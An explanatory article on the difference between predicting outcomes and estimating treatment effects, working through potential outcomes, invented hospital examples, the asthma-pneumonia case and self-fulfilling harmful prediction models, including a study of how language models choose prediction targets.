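# Predicting outcomes versus estimating the effect of acting on a recommendation

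## What is the difference between predicting an outcome and estimating the effect of an action?

Predicting an outcome means estimating how likely something is to happen to a person, given their records. Estimating the effect of an action means estimating how much that likelihood would change if someone took the action. A hospital may want to know which pneumonia patients are likely to die, and also which of them intensive care would save. It can use the same records to study both questions, and people often use the answer to one as if it answered the other.

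Prediction models now influence many decisions. Judges see scores for the chance that a defendant will miss a court date, doctors see ten-year risks of a heart attack, and caseworkers see rankings of jobseekers or homeless people. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2019 count that over 60% of the US population lives in places that use risk scores before trial. The paper argues that developers mostly build and judge these systems as pure prediction problems, relating a person's characteristics to an outcome. This leaves out the decision that comes between the two, which is the reason for having the system, so the paper includes that decision in the mathematics.

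Here, a treatment is any action that may change an outcome, such as a drug, a hospital admission, a reminder or a piece of advice. The past treatment policy is the rule or habit that determined who in the records got the treatment. Most of the difficulty comes from this policy, because it helped to produce the outcomes that a model learns from. In the standard example, a model rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk after hospitals had been giving them especially intensive care.

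### Potential outcomes

Statisticians make the distinction exact with potential outcomes. *Causal Inference* (Hernán and Robins, 2020) introduces the idea with two heart patients who each receive a transplant. Zeus dies within five days but would have lived without the transplant. Hera lives and would have lived anyway. Y is the outcome, with 1 for death and 0 for survival. Y(1) is the outcome a person would have with the treatment, and Y(0) is the outcome the same person would have without it. Zeus has Y(1) = 1 and Y(0) = 0, so the transplant killed him. Hera has Y(1) = 0 and Y(0) = 0, so the transplant made no difference to her survival. The treatment effect for one person is the difference, Y(1) − Y(0).

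Records show Y(1), the outcome with treatment, for people who received it and Y(0), the outcome without treatment, for people who did not, but never both for the same person. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. For example, a child who spends a year on a new arithmetic course cannot spend that same year on the old one. Holland points out that comparing a room before and after someone flicks a light switch reveals both outcomes only if the light would have stayed the same had nobody touched the switch. A lamp that flickers on its own would violate this assumption. With people, researchers usually estimate average effects instead of individual ones, learning about Y(1) from some people and Y(0) from others.

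According to *Challenges in Statistics* (2025), the notation goes back to Jerzy Neyman's work on randomised experiments in the 1920s, and Donald Rubin extended it in 1974 to studies in which the researcher only observes who gets which treatment.

An effect is always relative to some alternative, so "untreated" must be defined precisely. In medicine it often means ordinary care rather than no care. Writing Y(1) for a single person's outcome if treated also assumes that the outcome doesn't depend on who else is treated. That is reasonable for most drugs but wrong for vaccines, because vaccinating one person may protect others who are unvaccinated.

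### Four quantities

Let X be what the records hold about a person before the decision, such as age, test results and earlier diagnoses. E[Y | X] is then the average of Y among people with the same X. Since Y is 1 for a death and 0 otherwise, this average is their death rate.

The death rate recorded among people with characteristics X, under whatever treatment they received, is the observed risk, E[Y | X]. An ordinary model that learns to predict Y from X estimates this quantity. *From algorithms to action* (van Amsterdam, de Jong and colleagues, 2024) explains, for cancer care, that such a model's predictions implicitly assume doctors will keep making decisions as they always have.

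Untreated risk, E[Y(0) | X], is the rate at which the same people would die if none of them received the treatment. Doctors also call it baseline risk. A randomised trial, which assigns treatment by chance, would measure it in the control group.

The conditional average treatment effect, or CATE, is E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X], the average effect among people with the same recorded characteristics. Marketers call it uplift. When the outcome is death, a treatment that helps has a negative CATE, so it is often easier to talk about benefit, meaning the fall in risk. The CATE is still an average over people who may respond differently. Suppose that 200 out of 1,000 similar patients would die without a drug and 50 would die with it. Nobody could tell from these death rates whether the drug saved 150 people and harmed nobody, or saved all 200 and killed 50 others.

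The fourth quantity belongs to a decision rule and not to a kind of person. A rule, usually written π, assigns treatment or no treatment to each set of characteristics. Its policy value, E[Y(π(X))], is the average outcome that would result if everyone followed it. If π(X) is 1 for people whom the rule treats and 0 for the rest, a line of algebra gives

E[Y(π(X))] = E[Y(0)] + E[π(X) × CATE(X)].

The first term on the right is the death rate with nobody treated, which no rule can change, so a rule can affect the overall death rate only through the second term. If the number of places is limited and each costs the same, the best rule therefore assigns them to the people with the largest benefit. Liu and colleagues state the same result as a cut-off on the CATE, set by the budget.

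The effect of giving a recommendation differs from the effect of the treatment it recommends, because people may not follow it. Liu and colleagues describe a large pilot in which caseworkers largely ignored the job programmes that a tool suggested for their clients. *Mind the Gap* (Zhou, 2023) accounts for this difference by splitting the value of a recommendation rule into how people respond to the recommendation and how well the treatment works.

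### Three groups of patients

An invented example shows how much these quantities can differ. A hospital has three groups of 1,000 patients and a drug that helps some patients much more than others.

| Group | Who received the drug in the past | Death risk without it | Death risk with it | Observed risk | Deaths averted by treating all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Everyone | 20% | 5% | 5% | 150 |
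| B | A random half | 10% | 8% | 9% | 20 |
| C | No one | 40% | 39% | 40% | 10 |

The observed risks depend on the past treatment policy. Everyone in A received the drug, so A's observed risk is its treated risk, 5%. In B, the death rate was 10% for half the patients and 8% for the other half, so the observed risk is 9%. No one in C received the drug, so C's observed risk is its untreated risk, 40%. A model that learns from these records will predict 5%, 9% and 40%, and it will be exactly right as long as doctors keep following the same treatment policy.

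Now the hospital obtains 2,000 courses of the drug and decides to give them to the patients at highest risk. With no drug at all, 700 people would die. If the hospital ranks the groups by observed risk, it treats C and B, and 670 people die (390 in C, 80 in B and 200 in A). If it ranks them by untreated risk, it treats C and A, and 540 die (390 in C, 50 in A and 100 in B). If it ranks them by the drug's effect instead, it treats A and B, and 530 die.

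Past practice did better than the first of these rules. It used only 1,500 courses, and 50 + 90 + 400 = 540 patients died. A hospital that replaced past practice with the accurate model would use 500 more courses and lose 130 more patients.

In this version, most of the harm comes from using observed risk instead of untreated risk. Using the effect instead of untreated risk saves only ten more lives. This depends on the budget, and with 1,000 courses the second change matters more than the first.

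| Ranking by | Deaths with 2,000 courses | Deaths with 1,000 courses |
|---|---|---|
| Observed risk | 670 (C and B get the drug) | 690 (C) |
| Untreated risk | 540 (C and A) | 690 (C) |
| Effect | 530 (A and B) | 550 (A) |

In this example, ranking by a perfect estimate of untreated risk does no better than ranking by observed risk. Either ranking would give every course of the drug to C, where it barely works, and 140 people would die who would have survived under a ranking by effect. Using observed risk in place of untreated risk is one error and ranking by risk instead of effect is another, so correcting the first does not correct the second.

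### Taking observed risk for untreated risk

Observed risk equals untreated risk plus the share of people who received the treatment times the average effect among those people. For group A that is 20% + 1 × (−15%) = 5%, and for B it is 10% + 0.5 × (−2%) = 9%. Observed risk therefore understates untreated risk most for people who were treated often and benefited greatly, and a hospital would least want to pass over these people.

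The formula also shows that observed risk depends on who gets the drug, even when the patients and the drug stay the same. If the doctors had given the drug to a random half of A, its observed risk would have been 12.5%; if they had given it to no one, 20%. Observed risk can also fall after a reform. Liu and colleagues use the phrase "zombie predictions", which Koepke and Robinson coined in 2018 for court risk scores that are too high because their data predate changes in bail or the introduction of pretrial services.

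*Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2020) analyzes this problem for child-welfare hotlines. A call worker must decide whether to open an investigation, and a model predicts whether someone will report the family again within six months. Investigation can lead to services, and services can prevent the next report. A model of E[Y | X] will then mark as low-risk the families that the services helped. A correct model of untreated risk will also look bad when tested against the recorded outcomes, because its predictions will systematically differ from the outcomes of everyone who responded to treatment. In the invented hospital, a model that correctly put group A's untreated risk at 20% would seem to be off by a factor of four.

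The same thing can happen in everyday medicine. QRISK3 is a British algorithm that estimates a person's chance of a heart attack or stroke over the next ten years. *Prediction meets causal inference* (van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues, 2020) explains that QRISK3's developers started with people who were not taking statins, the common cholesterol-lowering drugs, but ignored whether those people began taking them later. Because some did, the score is the risk in a population where a certain share goes on to take statins. A doctor who reads it as the risk without statins will underestimate that risk and may prescribe too little. Doctors have good reason to read it that way, since, as *Treatment Drop-in* (Sperrin, Diaz-Ordaz and Pajouheshnia, 2021) points out, offering treatment to people with high scores already presumes that the score is the risk without treatment. The size of the error for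 a given patient depends on how many similar people started statins and how well the drugs worked for them.

Language models that write statistical code often make the same substitution unless the prompt steers them away from it. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target*, Zhang and Coston (2026) asked 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to build predictors for a child-welfare hotline, a care-management programme for patients and a job-training scheme. Each predictor was supposed to estimate the expected outcome without the intervention. When the prompt described the setting and the data but didn't hint at the problem, the six older models produced suitable code in none of their attempts for child welfare or healthcare, and in 20% for job training. The five newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, produced it in 23% of attempts for child welfare, 2% for healthcare and 78% for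 job training. Zhang and Coston suspect that the job-training figure is high because that dataset is a classic in the causal inference literature, which the models may have seen in training.

The prompts without a hint never stated which risk the user wanted, so the experiment partly measures which risk the models predict by default, not just whether they can predict the other one. Two other results support this. When the prompt described in ordinary words how the intervention affects outcomes and when people would use the predictions, the newer models wrote suitable code in 1,345 of 1,350 responses. Even without a hint, 57% of their child-welfare responses included an acknowledgment that past decisions had shaped the outcomes, but the code still predicted those outcomes. Most of these responses also included a warning that the output was not the risk without intervention, but a user who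 ran the code without reading the explanation would still get observed risk.

### Taking untreated risk for benefit

The people at highest risk without treatment are not necessarily the ones whom treatment helps most, even when that risk is estimated correctly. Untreated risk limits the possible benefit, since a drug cannot avert more deaths than would have occurred without it. But in group C, where 40% would die untreated, the drug reduces the risk of death by only one percentage point.

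A firm trying to keep customers may send discounts to those most likely to leave. Fernández-Loría and Provost (2021), in *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same*, point out that the firm should target the customers whom the discount will cause to stay, and some of those most likely to leave have already made up their minds. The same distinction matters in intensive care. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, a 2025 paper, considers ECMO, a machine that takes over the work of the heart and lungs. A patient with end-stage heart failure who cannot have a transplant and a patient who has just had one may both face a high risk of death. A rule that judges benefit by risk alone would treat them alike, even though the machine may be futile for the first patient and worth using for the second.

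Liu and colleagues' clearest measured example is American unemployment insurance. The Worker Profiling and Reemployment Services system scores new claimants by how long they are likely to stay on benefits, and requires those with high scores to take employment and training services. A 2003 study by Black and co-authors used a prediction model that improved on other states' models, and also estimated how much the services helped claimants across the range of scores. Predicted time on benefits was generally unrelated to the size of the effect. Better prediction could not have fixed this, because time on benefits was not what mattered for who gained from the services.

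The people at highest risk are sometimes also the ones an action helps most. For a time Cook County, which includes Chicago, used a chart that recommended supervised release for defendants whose predicted risk passed a threshold. In estimates reported by Liu and colleagues, supervision did somewhat more to prevent missed court dates among riskier defendants, so choosing defendants by risk was roughly right. But at the same level of risk, the effect differed a good deal by race and was larger on average for white defendants, which a single risk threshold doesn't take into account. Whether risk is a fair stand-in for benefit depends on the treatment and population, so it has to be checked in each case. *Artificial intelligence in central nervous system autoimmune diseases*, a 2026 review, warns that most models in its field estimate prognosis under existing care, and that a high predicted risk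 does not establish that a particular therapy will help.

The two errors are easy to confuse because the word "risk" covers both quantities. *Bridging Predictions and Interventions* (Raji, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a shorter restatement of the 2025 paper, defines the usual prediction model as E[Y | X]. It then contrasts a "prediction view", which ranks people by E[Y(0) | X], with a "policy intervention view", which ranks them by E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X]. This contrast works well for distinguishing need from benefit. But the usual model ranks people by E[Y(0) | X] only if its records come from untreated people or the treatment had no effect. The paper discusses the influence of past decisions separately, later on.

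Ranking by untreated risk can still be reasonable. An agency may believe that the worst-off should be helped first even if others would gain more, and child-welfare agencies, as Coston and colleagues note, set out to find the children in greatest danger. Liu and colleagues accept such reasons, and add that untreated risk is much easier to estimate than an effect. They object when agencies make this choice without noticing, by adopting whatever risk tool is available. In the invented hospital with 1,000 courses, putting the sickest first means that 140 people die who could have been saved, and a board defending that policy would have to justify those deaths. Ranking by observed risk can't be defended on grounds of need or fairness, because it puts group A last precisely because the drug had worked so well there.

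## What happened in the asthma and pneumonia case?

In the mid-1990s, a project led from the University of Pittsburgh tried to identify which pneumonia patients could safely recover at home. Pneumonia had sent more than 900,000 Americans to hospital in 1987, and hospital care cost about 18 to 28 times as much as home care. The researchers planned to predict each patient's chance of dying from what a doctor could learn in the emergency department. Doctors would then admit high-risk patients and send low-risk ones home with antibiotics.

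*The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes one of the project's tools, a program that searched for if-then rules. A typical rule labelled a patient low-risk if they were under 23 and had enough oxygen in their blood. A second program chose among the rules, counting a death in the low-risk group as a much worse mistake than a survivor in the high-risk group. The project's doctors wanted a death rate of only about 1% in the low-risk group. When each death in that group counted as much as 30 survivors in the high-risk group, the chosen rules labelled 1,521 of 4,352 test patients low-risk, and 15 of them died. The rules therefore met the doctors' target as a prediction of who would die in hospital.

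### The records held only hospital patients

The data covered 14,199 adults with pneumonia, all admitted to 78 American hospitals between July 1987 and December 1988. If admission is the treatment, the records contain every patient's outcome with admission, Y(1), but no patient's outcome at home, Y(0), so the observed risk is risk with hospital care. The data also lack positivity, the condition that every relevant kind of patient had some chance of being admitted and some chance of staying home.

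Ambrosino and colleagues warned that their model assumed patients who rarely died in hospital would not die more often at home. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (1997), Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues compared eight methods on the same records. They also explicitly assumed that a patient with a very low chance of dying in hospital would have a very low chance of dying at home. They would have preferred data from a trial that randomly sent patients home or to hospital, but they considered such a trial unethical because some severely ill patients would have gone home and done worse. They suggested instead randomly giving the prediction tool to some doctors and not others, then comparing how their patients fared and how many stayed at home.

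The assumption only has to hold for patients with a very low risk in hospital, which makes it fairly plausible. But it fails for any group whose risk is low because hospital care works so well for them.

The project later obtained better data. In *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005) used records of 2,287 patients from five institutions, including many whom doctors had treated at home. They predicted "dire outcomes", meaning death within 30 days, a severe complication, or admission to intensive care for problems such as respiratory failure. Following their best model would have sent 394 of the 686 test patients home. Doctors had sent 262 of these patients home and admitted the other 132. Five of the 394 had a dire outcome, and the paper's figures imply that three of those five had been admitted.

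Nobody knows how the 132 would have fared at home. The 2005 paper assumes they would have fared the same, and so estimates savings of almost $1.5 billion a year across American emergency departments. To support this assumption, it cites a controlled trial with 1,743 patients, in which giving doctors a model's mortality predictions reduced the use of hospital resources without harming patients. The trial is good evidence that such a tool can be safe on average, but weaker evidence about any small group, such as people with asthma, because harm to a few patients may barely change the average.

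### The asthma rule and the neural network

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that the rule-learning program produced a surprising rule from one of the project's datasets, that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than others. The rule seemed backwards because doctors regard asthma as a serious danger in pneumonia. It is known from later accounts by Rich Caruana, who worked on the project's neural networks, and appears in neither the 1995 paper nor the 1997 one, where asthma is one of the recorded variables.

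Their explanation is that hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that fewer of them died. On this account, the rule correctly described past outcomes. But a hospital that used it to decide whom to admit might have sent asthmatic patients home without the care that had kept earlier ones alive.

The neural networks were the most accurate models, but nobody could inspect what they had learned. The researchers reasoned that if the rule-learning program had found the asthma pattern, the networks surely had too. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method that gives each variable a weight, had also learned to associate asthma with lower risk, but someone could change the weight for asthma.

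The team could have corrected the networks for asthma too. According to Caruana and colleagues, the team rejected the networks because it couldn't tell what else needed correcting. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received especially aggressive care, a network might have learned that pregnancy was protective. The team therefore went ahead only with models that people could understand, such as logistic regression. The neural networks were never deployed, so no asthmatic patient was sent home because of a network's prediction.

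The accuracy lost through this choice is usually given as the difference between an AUC of 0.86 for the neural network and 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random person who had the outcome above a random person who did not. Both figures come from the 2005 study, so they are for predicting dire outcomes among 686 test patients, not deaths among the 14,199 hospital patients.

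Logistic regression's score of 0.774 probably exaggerates how much accuracy is lost by using it instead of the neural network. With 1,200 training cases, it scored 0.828 against the network's 0.866. Its score fell to 0.774 only when Cooper and colleagues used all 1,601 cases, and they suspected that their method of selecting variables was the cause. In the 1997 comparison, which used the larger hospital dataset, the death rates among patients each model predicted would survive were within one percentage point of each other for all eight models.

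### The 2015 reanalysis

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 hospital patients, of whom 10.86% had died, with a method meant to be both accurate and readable. A generalised additive model gives each variable its own curve and adds up the results. Their version also allows some pairs of variables to act together:

log odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The odds are the chance of dying divided by the chance of surviving. Each fⱼ is a curve for one variable, such as age, that a doctor can view on a graph. The model had 46 of these curves and 10 terms for pairs of variables. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, which combine many decision trees and are harder to read.

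The model still associated asthma with a lower risk of death. It also associated chronic lung disease and chest pain with a lower risk, which the original project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, like those with asthma, got care earlier and more aggressively, and they recommended looking into this before using the model.

The chest-pain finding may have a different explanation. The 2015 paper calls the variable "history of chest pain", but the matching entry in the 1997 list is pleuritic chest pain, a sharp pain on breathing that pneumonia itself can cause. If the variable records this pain, it describes a symptom of the current illness and is little evidence of whether the patient was already under a doctor's care. People who feel such pain may seek help sooner. The sickest patients may also be too confused to report it, and the database recorded a missing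 answer the same way as "no".

Doctors' decisions also affected other parts of the data. Patients with no recorded result for blood urea nitrogen, a kidney test, had a lower predicted risk, presumably because doctors didn't order the test for people who looked well. The clinical findings were the most abnormal from the first 48 hours in hospital, so some may date from after the decision the model was supposed to guide.

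### Four ways to repair the model

Whether the asthma term needs correcting depends on what the model is for. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana (2017) points out that an insurer setting prices would want to keep the term, because asthmatic patients who receive the usual care die less often. The term becomes dangerous when a hospital uses the model to decide who gets that care.

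The simplest fix is to delete the asthma term from the finished model. An asthmatic patient then gets the same score as an otherwise identical patient without asthma. Suppose the model gives the patient without asthma a 10% risk of death. If the asthma term lowers the predicted odds of death by 20%, roughly the difference in these data, the original model would give the asthmatic patient a risk of 8.2%. Deleting the term would raise that to 10%. This removes the false reassurance, but it also treats asthma as harmless, which the doctors didn't believe.

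Removing asthma from the data and retraining the model works less well, because other variables can carry the same information. This dataset includes a count of ten chronic conditions, one of which is asthma, and a separate yes-or-no entry for each condition. A model could therefore recover exactly who had asthma by subtracting the other nine entries from the count. Caruana also says that removing such variables does not solve the problem.

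An expert can instead redraw the term so that asthma raises the predicted risk. If it raised the odds by as much as it had lowered them, the patient's risk would become about 12%. The direction of the effect would then be correct, if the doctors are right about asthma. But the expert has to supply the size of the increase, since the records contain no asthmatic patients treated at home.

A third option is to leave asthmatic patients out of the training data. The model then cannot learn from their outcomes to associate asthma, or related variables such as wheezing, with lower risk. If someone uses it on an asthmatic patient anyway, it will predict their risk as if they did not have asthma. A hospital could avoid this by leaving decisions about asthmatic patients entirely to doctors, which would be sensible, but those patients would then get no benefit from the model.

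The last proposal is to relabel every asthmatic patient in the training data as having died. The model would then recommend admitting them all, but it would predict almost certain death for each one. Caruana and colleagues acknowledge that this confuses care with death. The relabeling could also raise the predicted risk of patients who resemble asthmatic ones, such as people who wheeze.

None of these repairs estimates the benefit of admission, because the records have no information about Y(0). If the term is deleted or asthmatic patients are dropped from the data, the model assigns asthmatic patients the risk that other patients had in hospital. Redrawing the term replaces the missing information with an expert's judgement, and relabelling replaces it with an invented outcome. Even a redrawn term that gave the true risk at home would estimate untreated risk, not the benefit of admission.

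The repairs also leave the rest of the model unchanged, so its predictions for everyone else still estimate their risk when they receive hospital care. Suppose patients with a certain blood result do well only because they receive antibiotics through a drip. The model will rate them low-risk, and a doctor reading its graphs may see nothing odd. The asthma rule stood out because it contradicted what doctors believed. A readable model makes such contradictions easier to spot, but it doesn't reveal errors that look medically reasonable.

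### Treatment thresholds and falling risk

Later work on the same pneumonia records found the same pattern. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues, 2025) estimates that, after adjustment for the other recorded variables, pneumonia patients with asthma had 20% lower odds of death. The odds were 18% lower for patients with chronic lung disease and more than 30% lower for those with chest pain. Intensive-care data more recent than these records show how treatment could produce similar patterns.

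The study also found that risk fell when some blood test results reached dangerous levels. Creatinine is a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail, so very high levels should predict worse survival. But in the pneumonia data, levels above 5 mg/dL were associated with better survival. Lengerich and colleagues suggest this happens because doctors treat patients more aggressively once a test result crosses a round number.

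An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose untreated patients at four rising levels of a blood test have death risks of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, and a treatment halves the risk at every level. If doctors treat only patients at the highest level, the observed risks will be 10%, 20%, 30% and 20%. A model will correctly predict that patients at the highest level die less often than those just below them. A hospital that assigned the treatment by predicted risk would prioritize patients at the third level over those at the fourth, who would benefit more.

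Lengerich and colleagues checked this idea in about three decades of records from intensive-care units at one Boston hospital. Unlike the pneumonia variables, these records include treatments. In the most recent of three datasets, the risk of death was highest at creatinine levels of 3 to 5 mg/dL and fell at higher levels. Use of continuous dialysis, in which a machine filters the blood around the clock, rose sharply at 3 mg/dL and again at 6 mg/dL.

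Sodium showed a similar pattern in all three datasets. The risk of death began to fall at 150 mEq/L, and patients above 155 were less likely to die than patients at 145, the top of the healthy range. The drop in risk coincided with greater use of water and electrolyte replacement.

A fall in risk just where treatment increases is reasonable evidence, but not proof, that the treatment helped, and the paper calls for prospective studies to establish the causal link. Very high creatinine can also mean long-standing kidney failure in someone already used to dialysis, who may be less acutely ill than that level usually indicates. The pattern also doesn't show that patients well below a threshold would benefit from earlier treatment, because the benefit may depend on how ill they are.

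### Was intensive care really the reason?

The intensive-care explanation for asthma is much less well tested than the explanation for sodium and creatinine. Caruana recounts that the team asked the doctors about the rule at the next project meeting. After thinking it over, the doctors said the pattern was probably real and that most asthmatic patients had probably been admitted at once, possibly even to intensive care. This was an informed guess, but the 2015 paper presents it as fact.

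None of these pneumonia studies reports checking the guess against treatment records. The 46 variables don't include intensive care, and Lengerich and colleagues matched treatments to blood tests but not to asthma. The records in the 2005 study would have suited a check better, because they noted intensive care and the reason for it. Cooper and colleagues used that information to define dire outcomes and to help train their network. A proper check would compare how often asthmatic patients and equally ill patients without asthma went to intensive care, and test whether any difference accounts for the asthmatic patients' better survival.

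The main dataset held only hospital patients, both with and without asthma, so admission alone cannot explain the pattern. Something else must explain it, such as differences between the two groups in the care they received after admission, how early they arrived, or how ill they had to be before a doctor admitted them, or an effect of asthma itself.

Differences in whom doctors admit could fully explain why asthma looked protective. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 pneumonia patients with asthma and 1,000 without, half of each group have a mild case, with a 2% risk of death, and half have a severe case, with an 18% risk, whether or not they have asthma. Doctors admit all the severe cases. They also admit every mild case with asthma, to be safe, but only 100 of the 500 mild cases without it. Among admitted patients, 100 of the 1,000 with asthma die, or 10%, compared with 92 of the 600 without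 it, or 15%. Asthma looks protective even though it doesn't change anyone's risk. Adjusting for severity would remove this gap only if the records included everything the doctors had noticed.

Two studies of critically ill patients suggest that better access to intensive care does not fully explain the lower death rate among patients with asthma, because everyone studied was already in intensive care. *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) examined 2,469 patients with severe sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Within 28 days, 21.6% of those with stable asthma had died, compared with 34.4% of those without asthma. After adjustment for severity and other illnesses, the rate of death was still about 35% lower with stable asthma. But the 17 patients having an acute asthma attack had about four times the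 odds of dying in intensive care as patients without asthma.

Huang and colleagues suggest that the immune responses involved in asthma may also help fight infection, or that asthma medicines may contribute to the lower risk. They had no data on patients' medicines or smoking, and only 125 patients had stable asthma, so the size of the effect is quite uncertain. If either suggestion is right, some of the lower risk might remain for patients treated at home.

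*Impact of chronic respiratory diseases on re-intubation rate in critically ill patients* (Shen, Ru and colleagues, 2021) covered 13,132 patients who had been on ventilators. After adjustment, the odds of dying in hospital were 37% lower with asthma but 64% higher with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, another long-term lung condition. Shen and colleagues note that researchers who found lower mortality among influenza patients with asthma had suggested early admission, milder illness and a quick response to treatment as reasons. In one of those influenza studies, with 1,520 patients, those with asthma were also less likely to need intensive care. This seems to conflict with the idea that hospitals send asthmatic patients to intensive care more readily, although influenza may differ from pneumonia.

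Both studies used the same database from one Boston hospital and may include many of the same patients, so they do not independently confirm each other. Doctors may also have moved asthmatic patients to intensive care earlier in their illness. Shen and colleagues could not determine why each patient had needed a ventilator, and someone who needs one because of an asthma attack may recover faster than someone whose lungs are failing for another reason.

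The possible explanations have different implications for sending asthmatic patients home.

| Why asthmatic patients in the records died less often | Would their lower risk persist at home? |
|---|---|
| They received more intensive care in hospital | No, and home could be dangerous |
| They sought help earlier | Partly, if early home treatment is enough |
| Doctors admitted milder cases if the patient had asthma | For the mild cases, perhaps, but not for the severe ones |
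| Their immune responses or medicines protected them | Possibly |

Several of these explanations may be true at once, and we can't tell from the pneumonia records which ones are. The objection to using the model for admission decisions holds whichever are true. Even if asthma itself protected these patients, the records include no one treated at home, so they could not have shown that sending asthmatic patients home was safe.

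## Can a model stay accurate while its use harms people?

No hospital ever used the pneumonia networks, so any harm from them stayed hypothetical. When a hospital acts on a model's predictions, it changes who receives treatment, and so changes the outcomes it will later use to check the model. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that this check can mislead badly, because some models score better after their use has harmed patients than they did before.

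Their example is a cancer centre that wants to cut back on palliative radiotherapy, a treatment for end-stage patients that has side effects. Until now every patient has had it. The centre builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour is growing. It then reserves the therapy for patients with the best predicted survival, assuming the side effects are worth bearing for them. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so they lose the therapy. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiation. The patients the therapy was helping now go without it and die earlier, while the others keep a therapy that does little for them.

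### A higher AUC and 200 more deaths

van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model harmful for a group if the group's average outcome is worse when doctors follow the model than it was under the past treatment policy. They call a model self-fulfilling, at a given treatment threshold, if its AUC after deployment is at least as high as before.

A model can be accurate while its use harms people, as in this invented example. A centre has 1,000 patients with fast-growing tumours and 1,000 with slow-growing ones. When everyone is treated, 40% of the first group and 60% of the second survive six months, exactly as the model predicts. Doctors then stop treating anyone whose predicted survival is below 50%. Six-month survival falls to 20% in the fast-growing group and stays at 60% in the slow-growing group.

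| | Before the model | After |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted survival, fast / slow | 40% / 60% | 40% / 60% |
| Actual survival, fast / slow | 40% / 60% | 20% / 60% |
| Deaths among 2,000 patients | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Mean squared error | 0.24 | 0.22 |

The AUC here compares survivors with patients who died, and ties count as half. For a model with only two scores, it is the average of the share of survivors who had the higher score and the share of the dead who had the lower one. The proofs in the paper's preprint (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) use this shortcut. Before deployment, 600 of the 1,000 survivors had slow tumours and 600 of the 1,000 dead had fast ones, which gives an AUC of 0.60. Afterwards, the shares are 600 of 800 survivors (75%) and 800 of 1,200 dead (67%), which gives 0.71.

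The squared error (the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome) also improves, because outcomes are easier to predict in a group where 80% die than in one where 60% do. Only calibration gets worse, since the model gives the fast group a 40% chance of living and 20% of them live.

The definition of harm compares the model's use with past practice. A hospital that runs short of an effective treatment has to withhold it from someone, so any rule it adopts for doing so is harmful by this definition. The definition also counts only the predicted outcome, so avoided side effects don't offset the harm. In the radiotherapy example, the stronger objection is that using the model led the centre to withdraw therapy from the wrong half of the patients. Withdrawing it from the slow group instead would have saved just as many treatments without losing any patients.

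Doctors sometimes reserve treatment for patients with good prospects. Van Amsterdam and colleagues note that the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer exists partly to spare patients with a poor prognosis from treatment that doctors expect to be futile. A prediction can bring about its own outcome most directly when the patient is in a coma. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2021) describes how doctors predict a poor outcome and withdraw life support because of it, and the patient then dies. Nobody can then tell from the patient's record whether the prediction was wrong.

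### When a change in AUC reveals harm

The AUC rises when the two groups' outcomes move apart and falls when they move together. If only one group's treatment has changed, that is enough to work out whether the group did better or worse. Suppose the AUC goes up after a centre withdraws treatment from patients with a poor prognosis. The good-prognosis group is getting the same care as before, so the gap can have widened only because the poor-prognosis group now does worse. van Amsterdam and colleagues work through all the combinations:

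| Whom doctors treat under the model | Past policy | Whose treatment changes | AUC rises | AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good prognosis | Treat everyone | Poor-prognosis group loses it | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Patients with a good prognosis | Treat no one | Good-prognosis group gains it | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients at high risk | Treat everyone | Low-risk group loses it | Beneficial | Harmful |
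| Patients at high risk | Treat no one | High-risk group gains it | Harmful | Beneficial |

A rising AUC is a bad sign in two of the four situations and a good sign in the other two. For example, suppose a second hospital has a different therapy that none of its patients have received. Without it, 20% of patients with fast tumours and 40% of those with slow tumours survive. The therapy does nothing for fast tumours but raises survival for slow ones to 60%. The hospital adopts a model and treats only the slow group. Its AUC rises from 0.62 to 0.71, and 200 more of every 1,000 patients with slow tumours survive. The two hospitals now have identical survival rates and AUCs, though one model caused 200 deaths and the other prevented 200. Outcomes and predictions from after deployment aren't enough to tell which model did harm, because the difference lies in what each hospital did before.

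The paper also proves that a self-fulfilling result is certain if a treatment never harms either group and doctors give it to patients with a good prognosis. The AUC then cannot fall, because either the good-prognosis group gains a useful treatment or the poor-prognosis group loses one, and either change widens the gap between their outcomes. This holds whatever the AUC was in the historical data, so a model that did very well in validation studies is as exposed to the problem as one that did poorly.

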